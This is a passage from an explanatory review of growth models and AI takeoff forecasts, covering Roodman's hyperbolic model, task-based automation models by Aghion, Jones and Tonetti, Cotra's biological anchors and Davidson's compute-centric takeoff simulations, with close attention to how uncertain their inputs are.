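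Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that, ignoring depreciation and shocks, each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the last. The median date of the singularity is 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account (Roodman 2020), gives a 95 per cent range of 2031 to 2063. This range covers imprecision in the parameters but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make an explosion possible but not inevitable, but the fitted model put the probability of avoiding one at about 1 in 10^69. That near-certainty depends mainly on accepting the equation.

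He varied the data to see how far the results moved:

| Data | Scale effect B | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From one million BC, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From one million BC, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Preferred series, early output scaled down | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred series, early output scaled up | 0.62 | 2043 |
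| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's figures, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories that Roodman simulated from 10,000 BC. Some agreement is expected because he had fitted the model to the same data, so he also fitted it only to the data before a given date and simulated forward to that date. Output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of these forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. The four values since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, the percentiles of the 14 points he tested should have been scattered evenly, without such runs. The smooth curve predicted too little growth during the industrial revolution and too much in recent decades, which counts in favour of jumps.

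### How far to trust the ancient figures

Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so researchers have to estimate it. Roodman assumed an income of 400 dollars per person in 10,000 BC, took Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards, and filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. As a result, income in his series falls slightly in the century of the Black Death, though historians think that survivors in Europe became richer. DeLong applied the relation between population growth and income in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to the distant past. His estimates show income rising by about a fifth between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's show a slight fall.

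The population figures are also uncertain, and they are not independent, because authors have often copied or adjusted earlier estimates. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures both Kremer and Roodman use, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data for the early eras are "pretty poor".

Kremer replies that random errors would work against his finding. Underestimating the population at one date makes growth to the next look too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly. This argument holds for random errors but not for errors that come from a shared assumption. Roodman replies that his results barely change when he scales the earliest output figures down to about a third or up to nearly three times their value. But he moved all the early figures in the same direction, so this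 barely tests whether growth accelerated steadily during the farming era.

The broad acceleration is much more certain. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent from then to the year 1, by 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600, and by about 2 per cent in the 1960s. Errors in the data are unlikely to change that order, but they could easily hide whether the rate rose smoothly or in steps.

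### The slowdown since the 1960s

The recent data are reliable, and they count against the smooth law. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5. Output growth has held up better but has not accelerated as the curve requires. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median predicted date of the singularity was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data moved it to 2047. Hanson's preferred model also fits the recent data poorly. Its parameters imply that output should have doubled about every 13 years since 2000, but in Roodman's series doubling took 19 years. Part of the gap arises because DeLong's figures, unlike Roodman's, allow for the improving quality of goods.

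Roodman answers that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that a century of steady growth is short compared with the whole record. He also argues that standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. If every input depends on output, steady growth is almost impossible and the economy tends to explode or decay. It can explode even when ideas get harder to find, because a larger economy spends more on looking for them. With his illustrative values for the other inputs, β would have to exceed about 10 to hold output stable, and he estimates it at 4 from American data.

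However, this argument holds only if more output keeps producing more of every input, including people. Kremer's loop worked because better technology led to more potential inventors, which no longer happens in rich countries. AI that does research could restore that link, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion. But the strength of the new link would depend on how AI does research, and Roodman's estimate of the scale effect is little evidence of that because it comes mostly from the growth of farming populations.

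Roodman also does not expect infinite output. He takes the singularity as a sign that the system is unstable, possibly both upward and downward. In one of his simulations, where production uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses.

### A test for slow and fast takeoff

Long-run output also gave people a way to define "slow" and "fast" AI takeoff, terms they often left vague when arguing over which would happen. Cunningham quotes a definition that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

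Even in the slow version, output would double in four years, which requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly five times the average since 2000. This version is called "slow" only because people would see a few years of very rapid growth before the most extreme phase.

The two readings of history also imply different takeoff speeds under Christiano's definition. On a smooth hyperbolic path with Roodman's B of 0.55, the four-year doubling ends about 8.6 years before the singularity and the first one-year doubling begins about 3.2 years before it, so takeoff is slow. The same holds for any B below 2, including Kremer's value of about 1. Hanson's next mode would be a fast takeoff. If it doubled output every 2.3 weeks and arrived as gradually as industry did in his model, output would grow by less than half in the four years before the one-year doubling began.

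The test measures output, which could lag well behind what AI systems can do if firms take years to adopt them. It also cannot settle the question until output has doubled in four years or less, so both sides could go on disagreeing until the takeoff was well under way.

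## When does automation produce accelerating growth in economic models?

AI could revive the loop that Kremer described, because firms can buy more computers whenever output grows and use them for work that only people do today. Economists usually model this as automation. The main theme of the standard treatment, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), is that whatever is essential and hard to improve may hold back growth.

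### Tasks and bottlenecks

In their model, output requires a large number of tasks, spread along a scale from 0 to 1. With the elasticity of substitution written as σ, the rule that combines them is

Y = A [∫ X_i^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, X_i is the amount of task i that gets done, and A is general productivity. People do the tasks that firms have not yet automated, and machines can do the rest. If σ is above 1, plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, as Aghion and colleagues mostly assume, every task is essential and the scarce ones limit output.

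With σ = 0.5, output is A divided by the average of 1/X_i. Suppose A is 1 and every X_i is 1, so output is 1. If machines then do half of the tasks in unlimited amounts, 1/X_i falls to zero for those tasks and the average falls from 1 to 0.5. Output therefore only doubles, to 2.

In that calculation, the workers from the automated half are idle. If they all move to the other half and are as good at those tasks as the people already there, each remaining task gets done twice as much. Output then rises to 4, which is much higher but still finite.

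Nobody can count the tasks in a real economy, so *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) restates the result in terms of spending. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of spending on the automated tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software's share of American output) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
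| One third (half of all pay, standing in for cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

(Output as a multiple of its starting level. Jones and Tonetti print 1.18 where the formula gives 1.19.)

At σ = 1 every entry would be infinite. The choice of σ therefore matters more than almost anything else in these models, and nobody has measured it for tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. The studies they rely on, of how easily capital replaces labour, mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ for tasks must be lower because those studies include the effect of firms automating more tasks. This is a reasonable argument for a value below 0.7, but it is also consistent with values well above or below 0.3.

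In the one-third row, the displaced workers also stay idle. If they could all do the remaining human work as well as the people already doing it, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 per cent instead of 19.

### Why past automation did not speed up growth

A model of automation has to explain why growth in rich countries has stayed fairly steady through two centuries of automation. In an older version with σ = 1, growth and the share of income paid to owners of capital both rise as firms automate more, but both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

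With σ below 1, automation has two opposing effects on capital's share of income. Automating more tasks raises it. But machines also become more plentiful, which makes automated goods cheaper, and people don't buy enough extra to offset the lower price, so the share of spending on those goods falls, as it has in agriculture. In one simulation, Aghion and colleagues let firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth is steady and capital's share settles at about a third, even though machines end up doing nearly all tasks. The other two-thirds goes to people, who are concentrated on a shrinking set of essential tasks.

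The simulation shows that steady growth is compatible with almost complete automation. It does not show that the economy works this way, because the authors chose the parameters. For this result, they also had to rule out any technical progress other than automation. They wrote that economists didn't know enough to say what determines the pace of automation.

### Automating production and automating research

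Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite by a fixed date, called a finite-time singularity.

Automating all of production gives Type I. Output is then AK, where K is the stock of machines, and machines can build more machines. The growth rate of output is

g + sA − δ

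where g is the growth rate of technology, s is now the share of output invested, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Since A keeps rising, so does growth. Suppose technology improves by 2 per cent a year, people invest 20 per cent of output, 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, and A starts at 0.25. Output grows by 2 per cent a year at first, 7 per cent after 35 years, 17 per cent after 70 and 37 per cent after 105. Even this explosion could take a century to become dramatic.

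Automating research can produce Type II growth, because better ideas then lead to more machines that find ideas. If research is fully automated but people still do production, the research equation becomes dA/dt = K A^(1−β). The model has a singularity if β is below 1. If β is about 3, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole American economy, growth slows instead, even with no human researchers.

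Growth can also explode when machines do only some of the tasks, provided that σ is 1. Let a be the automated share of production tasks and m the automated share of research tasks. If a one per cent improvement in technology raises output by one per cent, the condition is

m / (β(1−a)) > 1

With β at 3 and a at one third, m would have to exceed 2, which is impossible, so automating research alone is not enough. If firms automate the same share of research and production, that share must exceed 75 per cent. As a approaches 1, the condition holds for any β, so once machines also do all the production, an explosion occurs even if ideas get harder to find. The proof Aghion and colleagues published had a mistake in its last step, but the economist Philip Trammell found it and supplied a correct proof, so the result stands.

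An explosion in intelligence need not cause an explosion in output. Aghion and colleagues also split tasks into cognitive and physical ones and let AI improve only itself. If physical tasks are essential, even infinite intelligence directly adds only a limited amount to output. They get a singularity in output only by assuming that superintelligence also speeds up innovation in physical work without limit.

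They give several reasons to doubt that assumption. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits. AI might read and combine far more knowledge than any human researcher, removing one reason ideas get harder to find. But they note that if a field is running out of good ideas, searching better won't add any.

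### Signs of an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for the effects of σ in economic statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. He reasoned that rapid progress in computing leads to a singularity only if information can easily replace other inputs. In that case, productivity growth should be speeding up, and capital, especially information capital, should be taking a growing share of income. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. He used measured data but relied on his growth model to link them to a future singularity.

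In similar but more recent figures from Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Computing became much more plentiful over that period, but its price fell even faster, as σ below 1 predicts. The main weakness of this evidence is that the computers it covers could do few of the tasks people do. If AI can take over whole jobs, people might start spending a larger share of income on computing, and data published in 2024 could hardly show that yet.

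### Growth above 30 per cent a year

Growth can be extremely fast without a singularity, so some authors use a numerical threshold instead. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, called growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year. That is about ten times the recent rate, and output would double in less than three years. He thought such growth was plausible within the century if AI could widely replace human labour. He had no data on economies with AI workers, so he relied on his judgement about which growth models to trust.

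Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also asked whether growth could rise about tenfold, and gave three reasons to think so. The first is increasing returns. Doubling all workers and machines roughly doubles output with existing technology, but it also doubles the number of researchers, so technology improves and output more than doubles. Extra output can buy more AI workers, but not more human workers. The second reason is that the AI workforce could grow very quickly. The third is that automation would produce a large one-off gain if it happened quickly. In the example above, where output rises to 4, growth would average 32 per cent a year if the change took five years, even though σ is 0.5 and no variable in the equations explodes.

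They weighed nine counterarguments against this, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They found none decisive but thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, partly because energy, land and capital may be hard to expand quickly. This conclusion is also a judgement of plausibility rather than an estimate.

Task models can also produce very small growth estimates. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) multiplied the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each, using existing estimates of both. According to Jones and Tonetti, he found that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of the inputs and got 0.7. These figures rest on more data than the forecasts of 30 per cent, but the calculation has no feedback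 loop, so it can't show whether AI that improves research would start one.

### Weak links

Charles Jones has since become the best-known advocate of the view that bottlenecks will make any acceleration slow. He calls essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his comparison that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects large gains only once machines do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. He also warns that the harms could come sooner, because breaking a single link can do great damage.

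Jones and Tonetti first tried to estimate how much past productivity growth came from automation. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch brings no immediate gain. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people do. For American private business since 1950, they found that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. Without further automation after 1950, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have been lost.

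This calculation takes productivity growth and income shares from official statistics, but the share of tasks automated comes from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti had it list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each was automated in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, and firms automated 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. When Jones and Tonetti halved that rate as a check, the 3.6-point gap fell to 0.1, so the finding that machines improve much faster than people depends on ChatGPT's labels being about right.

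They then simulated the future, letting automation speed up research and research speed up automation. In one case, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer sector.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer sector |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly advantage of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
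| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of feedback (above 1, growth explodes) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Eventual outcome | about 19% a year, after a very long transition | infinite income by about 2060 |

(The last two rows apply if the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.)

In the private business case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti also varied how much work machines can ever do. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which they put at 0.5 per cent a year "via introspection". If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the private business case, growth looks the same in both scenarios for the next 75 years, so no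 one could tell from growth statistics which one was coming.

The long-run outcome is much less certain than the slow start. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the strength of feedback:

(rate at which people improve + automation rate/(1−σ)) / current growth of total output

With their inputs of 0.5, 1.7 and 3 per cent and σ = 0.3, this is just below 1. Increasing σ to 0.4 raises it to about 1.1, so growth would eventually explode even in the cautious case. Halving the automation rate instead lowers it to about 0.57, which implies long-run growth of 1.3 per cent a year. Both changes are well within the uncertainty of the inputs.

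The speed of the early acceleration is also disputable, because it depends on how fast machines improve. Private business since 1950 may be a poor guide to AI. The computer-sector case starts with growth at twice its actual rate, so it is better read as a thought experiment than as a forecast. Jones and Tonetti marked their March 2026 paper as preliminary, and the headline numbers have changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026) discusses a fast case in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

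### Feedback between sectors

Most of these models have a single kind of technology. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) has several, and progress in one sector helps research in others. For example, better chips run more AI researchers, who improve software, which makes each chip more useful for designing the next one. Higher output also pays for more research and computing. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops are strong enough together. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the plain-language version by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives the condition that each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar in output.

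A simplified version shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks that people used to do, in every sector, and the amount of AI labour rises by 1 per cent. Labour in each sector, human and AI together, then rises by f per cent. In the long run this has three effects on how much AI labour the economy can afford:

- hardware efficiency rises by f times the returns to hardware research;
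- software efficiency rises by f times the returns to software research;
- output, and with it spending on AI, rises by f times (1 + the returns to other research divided by labour's share of income).

If these add up to more than 1 per cent, the loop more than reproduces itself. With returns of 5 for hardware, 1 for software and a third for everything else, and with labour receiving two-thirds of income, the total is f × (5 + 1 + 1.5), or 7.5f. Growth therefore explodes once f is above about 13 per cent.

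Davidson and colleagues calibrate a model in which AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector. They took the returns to research from published estimates, including those of Bloom and colleagues, and labour's share of income from current data. The share of tasks that AI automates is a hypothetical input. Automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating 13 per cent makes growth explosive.

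The threshold is low mostly because of hardware. Chips have improved enormously for each increase in research effort, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward an explosion as automating one in ordinary production. In the simplified version, lowering the returns to hardware research from 5 to 1 raises the threshold from 13 to 29 per cent, and removing the hardware and software loops raises it to 67 per cent. The low threshold therefore depends on the returns to research in chip design staying as high as they have been in the past.

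With returns of exactly 1, fully automating software research puts the software loop at the threshold by itself, so a little automation elsewhere is enough to push the economy past it. In what Davidson and colleagues call an "illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration", full automation of software research and a small amount of automation in the rest of the economy lead to a singularity within six years. But an explosion can also take many decades when the economy is close to the threshold, so knowing that the economy has crossed it is little help in predicting when the explosion will happen.

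Both the 13 per cent and the six years assume σ = 1, the value at which bottlenecks disappear. Davidson and colleagues state this assumption and consider bottlenecks important. If σ is lower, each additional AI worker is less useful than the last, because the tasks that only people can do hold up the rest, and the feedback weakens as it continues. They show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. The pace required depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti measured the past pace at 1.7 per cent of remaining tasks a year in private business as a whole and 4.2 per cent in the computer sector, but mostly over decades when AI automated almost nothing.

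## What do compute-centric models estimate?

Compute-centric models are meant to predict what share of tasks AI will be able to do, and when. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model takes that share as an input, so its threshold of 13 per cent of tasks is of limited use to a forecaster who doesn't know when AI will reach it. In compute-centric models, an AI system's capability depends on the effective compute used to train it. The models forecast effective compute, which grows through spending on computing, cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms, all of which people can at least partly measure.

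Compute-centric models measure computing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. To allow for better algorithms, modellers estimate how many FLOP the same result would have required with 2020 algorithms. This makes the strong assumption that enough extra computing could have made up for any algorithm not yet invented in 2020. Yudkowsky rejected it because he expected a change of approach that no such conversion could capture. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that no such change had come by early 2026 and that the measure has mostly held up.

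### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the first detailed forecast of this kind in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computing it took to "train" the brain. There are several ways to count this. Epoch AI lists the six that she used:

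| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computing by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | training a brain-sized model with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same brain-sized model, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
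| Neural network, long horizon | the same brain-sized model, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | computing by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

(The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are far too low.)

The "horizon" here is how much experience a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. With a longer horizon, each piece of feedback takes more compute. This horizon differs from METR's time horizon, which measures how long tasks take people, although Alexander uses METR's results to rule out the shortest anchor.

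Cotra chose the weights by judgement. A direct calculation for the lifetime anchor gave about 10^27 FLOP. She thought this was too low, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and partly because it implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft, would have been enough for transformative AI. She raised the median tenfold and gave the anchor little weight. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, and that their nervous systems did as much computing, on average, as a nematode worm's. The lowest and highest medians differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the spread mostly reflects disagreement among the analogies.

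Cotra then forecast when a developer could afford so much computing. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. These trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. (Alexander gives 3.6 for the old forecast, but that doesn't match Cotra's inputs.) The model's median date for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, with about an 8 per cent chance of arrival before 2030.

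A simple calculation gives a date close to Cotra's. The median requirement across all the anchors was about 10^35 FLOP, about 33 billion times what PaLM used. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year from 2022, it reaches that level in about 26 years, in 2048. At the 10.7-fold annual growth that Epoch AI later measured, it takes about ten years and reaches that level in 2032.

Most of the difference comes from algorithms. According to Alexander, Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, when it improved by about 200 per cent. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can't work on it directly, as they can on an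 image test. She warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is slow for easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

The anchors mattered less. Alexander reports that using only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by about two and a half years at Cotra's growth rate and about one year at the measured rate.

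In 2022, Cotra brought her own median forward to about 2040, largely because she thought that AI able to do most AI research would be enough to transform the world.

### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on progress until transformative AI arrives. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, included the help that weaker systems would give before then. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned for doing them in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year, whether or not they do so, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson estimated that automating 20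 per cent of tasks would add about 10 trillion dollars a year to world output.

His calculation has two parts: how much more effective compute full automation requires than 20 per cent automation, and how fast effective compute grows in between. Davidson's best guess for the first, which he calls the effective FLOP gap, is a factor of 10,000, though he considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. His evidence points in several directions:

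- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. Having tried both, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which makes it about 100,000.
- A 10 per cent larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", a brain ten times larger would add 120 points, which he thought enough to cover the gap. A model ten times larger might take 100 times the computing to train.
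- If AI could learn the easier tasks with feedback every ten seconds but needed a month for the hardest, the gap would exceed 100,000.
- Firms find it hard to automate part of a job without reorganising the rest. AI that can readily take over 20 per cent of tasks may therefore be nearly capable of doing them all, which would make the gap smaller.

Nobody had built a system at either end of the gap, so none of this evidence measures it. The comparison with brain size also treats intelligence as a single scale, although AI may be far better at some tasks than at others. Charts that label amounts of compute with human ages depend on a similar analogy. Davidson says the evidence only weakly informs his choice. He puts his median at 1,000 to 10,000 in slides titled *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*

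For the second part, he first worked out how fast people would cross the gap without help from AI. He assumed that investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6 per cent of tasks, and that developers then quickly put a larger share of the world's chips into the largest training run. That share can't rise for long, so growth in effective compute slows from about fivefold a year to 2.5-fold. On these assumptions, crossing the gap takes about eight years.

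### One run through the loop

AI shortens the time research takes by doing some of the work. If it takes over a share x of research tasks and people move to the rest, research goes 1/(1−x) times as fast. Better chips and algorithms then allow larger training runs, which produce AI that can do more of the tasks.

A simplified run assumes that AI can do 20 per cent of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36, which are Davidson's best guesses. Each tenfold increase between those points adds another 20 percentage points. The run also assumes that higher spending multiplies effective compute by 1.6 a year and that human research on chips and algorithms doubles it every year. These two rates are roughly in line with his figure of eight years.

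| Effective compute | Tasks AI can do | Research speed-up | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^32 FLOP | 20% | 1.25 | 3.8-fold | 1.7 years |
| 10^33 FLOP | 40% | 1.7 | 5-fold | 1.4 years |
| 10^34 FLOP | 60% | 2.5 | 9-fold | 1.1 years |
| 10^35 FLOP | 80% | 5 | 50-fold | 0.6 years |
| 10^36 FLOP | 100% | | | |

The whole run takes 4.8 years instead of eight. If research sped up continuously rather than in four steps, it would take 4.0 years. In the continuous version, each factor of ten in the gap takes about a year, so a 100-million-fold gap takes about eight.

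This simplified run omits two effects that work in opposite directions. Ideas get harder to find, so each speed-up wears off as research advances. But AI workers would soon outnumber the people they replaced, making research faster than the table shows. With unlimited AI workers, the speed-up in Davidson's model would be 1/(1−x)³, or eightfold when AI does half the tasks. The exponent of 3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution σ of about 0.67. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the speed-up would be only 2.7-fold.

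Davidson's own simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, includes both effects. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its three core equations, which cover the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines human labour, machines and AI. At every step, the simulation computes the size of the largest training run, converts it into a share of tasks that AI can do, and uses that share to calculate the next step's output, chips and software. As output grows, the economy spends more on chips.

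With Davidson's best guesses, crossing the gap takes about five years. Without automation, it takes 14 years according to the full *Takeoff speeds report* and about 12 according to his summary. Davidson concludes that automation makes the crossing about 2.5 times faster, but the speedup ranges from 1.7 to 4.5 times across the five scenarios he compared.

He then ran the simulation 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. The median time to cross the gap was 2.9 years, and 80 per cent of the runs that reached full automation by 2100 took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is shorter than five years for two reasons. He discarded draws which implied that AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. The median date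 for full automation was 2043. (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians, 3.6 years and 2045.)

Davidson drew values for the effective compute needed for full automation from a slightly adjusted version of Cotra's distribution, and values for the other inputs from ranges he chose himself. The 80 per cent interval therefore reflects Cotra's and Davidson's judgement about the inputs and is not a statistical margin of error. Davidson widened it to between 0.3 and 20 years, with a median of three, after allowing for sudden jumps in capability and for delays in putting AI to work.

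### How much of the answer comes from data?

The inputs to Davidson's model have very different origins:

| Basis | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Measured trends | past growth in computing per dollar and in spending on hardware research; past gains in algorithmic efficiency on specific tasks |
| Borrowed from economics | the research equation; the rule for combining tasks; rough evidence on how far unautomated tasks hold back the rest |
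| Judgement | the effective compute needed for full automation; the gap; when investors wake up and how fast they then spend; how much easier AI research is to automate |

Even the first row contains some judgement. For hardware, Davidson fitted the research equation to historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced about five doublings in computing per dollar. For software, the same method gave 1.25 doublings, which is the quantity r in the research equation. This estimate assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years. Most measurements showed it doubling every one to two years, but he chose a longer time because he expected slower progress on general AI. With the measured rates and the same research spending, r would have been between 1.6 and 3.1. He based his forecasts of spending after the wake-up on precedents such as wartime munitions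 production and American defence research after the Second World War.

To find out which inputs mattered most, Davidson moved each one from its cautious to its aggressive value while leaving the others alone. He ranked them by their effect on the time to cross the gap:

1. the effective compute needed for full automation;
2. the gap;
3. how much effort researchers waste by working in parallel;
4. the returns to software research;
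5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work;
6. how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research;
7. how far a model can make up for less training by thinking longer.

The two highest-ranked inputs are both judgements. In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI calls this exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Changing one input at a time misses the effects of changing several together, and an input ranks higher if its author gives it a wider range. Another set of simulations still shows the influence of the first input. When Davidson lowered the median requirement for full automation from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median time to cross the gap fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years and the median date moved from 2043 to late 2033.

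The size of the gap directly affects how long takeoff lasts, because it is the factor by which effective compute has to grow. In his slides, Davidson expects effective compute to grow about 20-fold a year during takeoff. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes about nine months to cross and a 100-million-fold gap about six years. He also varies the growth rate, which gives extremes of half a year and 16 years. Nobody has measured the gap, so someone who accepts all his equations and measured trends could still expect either a sudden takeoff or a long one.

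The gap also determines how much compute the easier tasks require. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the model uses the requirement for full automation and the gap to derive the whole curve relating effective compute to automated tasks. Getting from 1 to 20 per cent of tasks always takes half as many tenfold increases in compute as getting from 20 to 100 per cent. If a forecaster keeps the 20 per cent level at 10^32 FLOP but raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39, the requirement for the first 1 per cent falls from 10^30 to about 3 × 10^28, and investors increase their spending sooner. A higher estimate for the hardest tasks therefore lowers the estimate for the easiest ones, though nothing known about the tasks justifies that connection. Davidson thought the range from 1 to 20 per cent was probably wider than this, but a wider range would often have implied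 that the AI of 2022 could already do more than it did.

The same feature affects how to read a trade-off he emphasises. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a larger gap slows takeoff but brings full automation forward, because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up research. In an earlier post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that AI able to do 20 per cent of tasks across the economy would be able to do 20 to 40 per cent of those in AI research, and would make that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The trade-off follows from the model but need not hold in the world. If tasks prove hard to automate because firms struggle to use AI or good training data runs out, takeoff could be slow and full automation could also come late.

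### GATE and current growth rates

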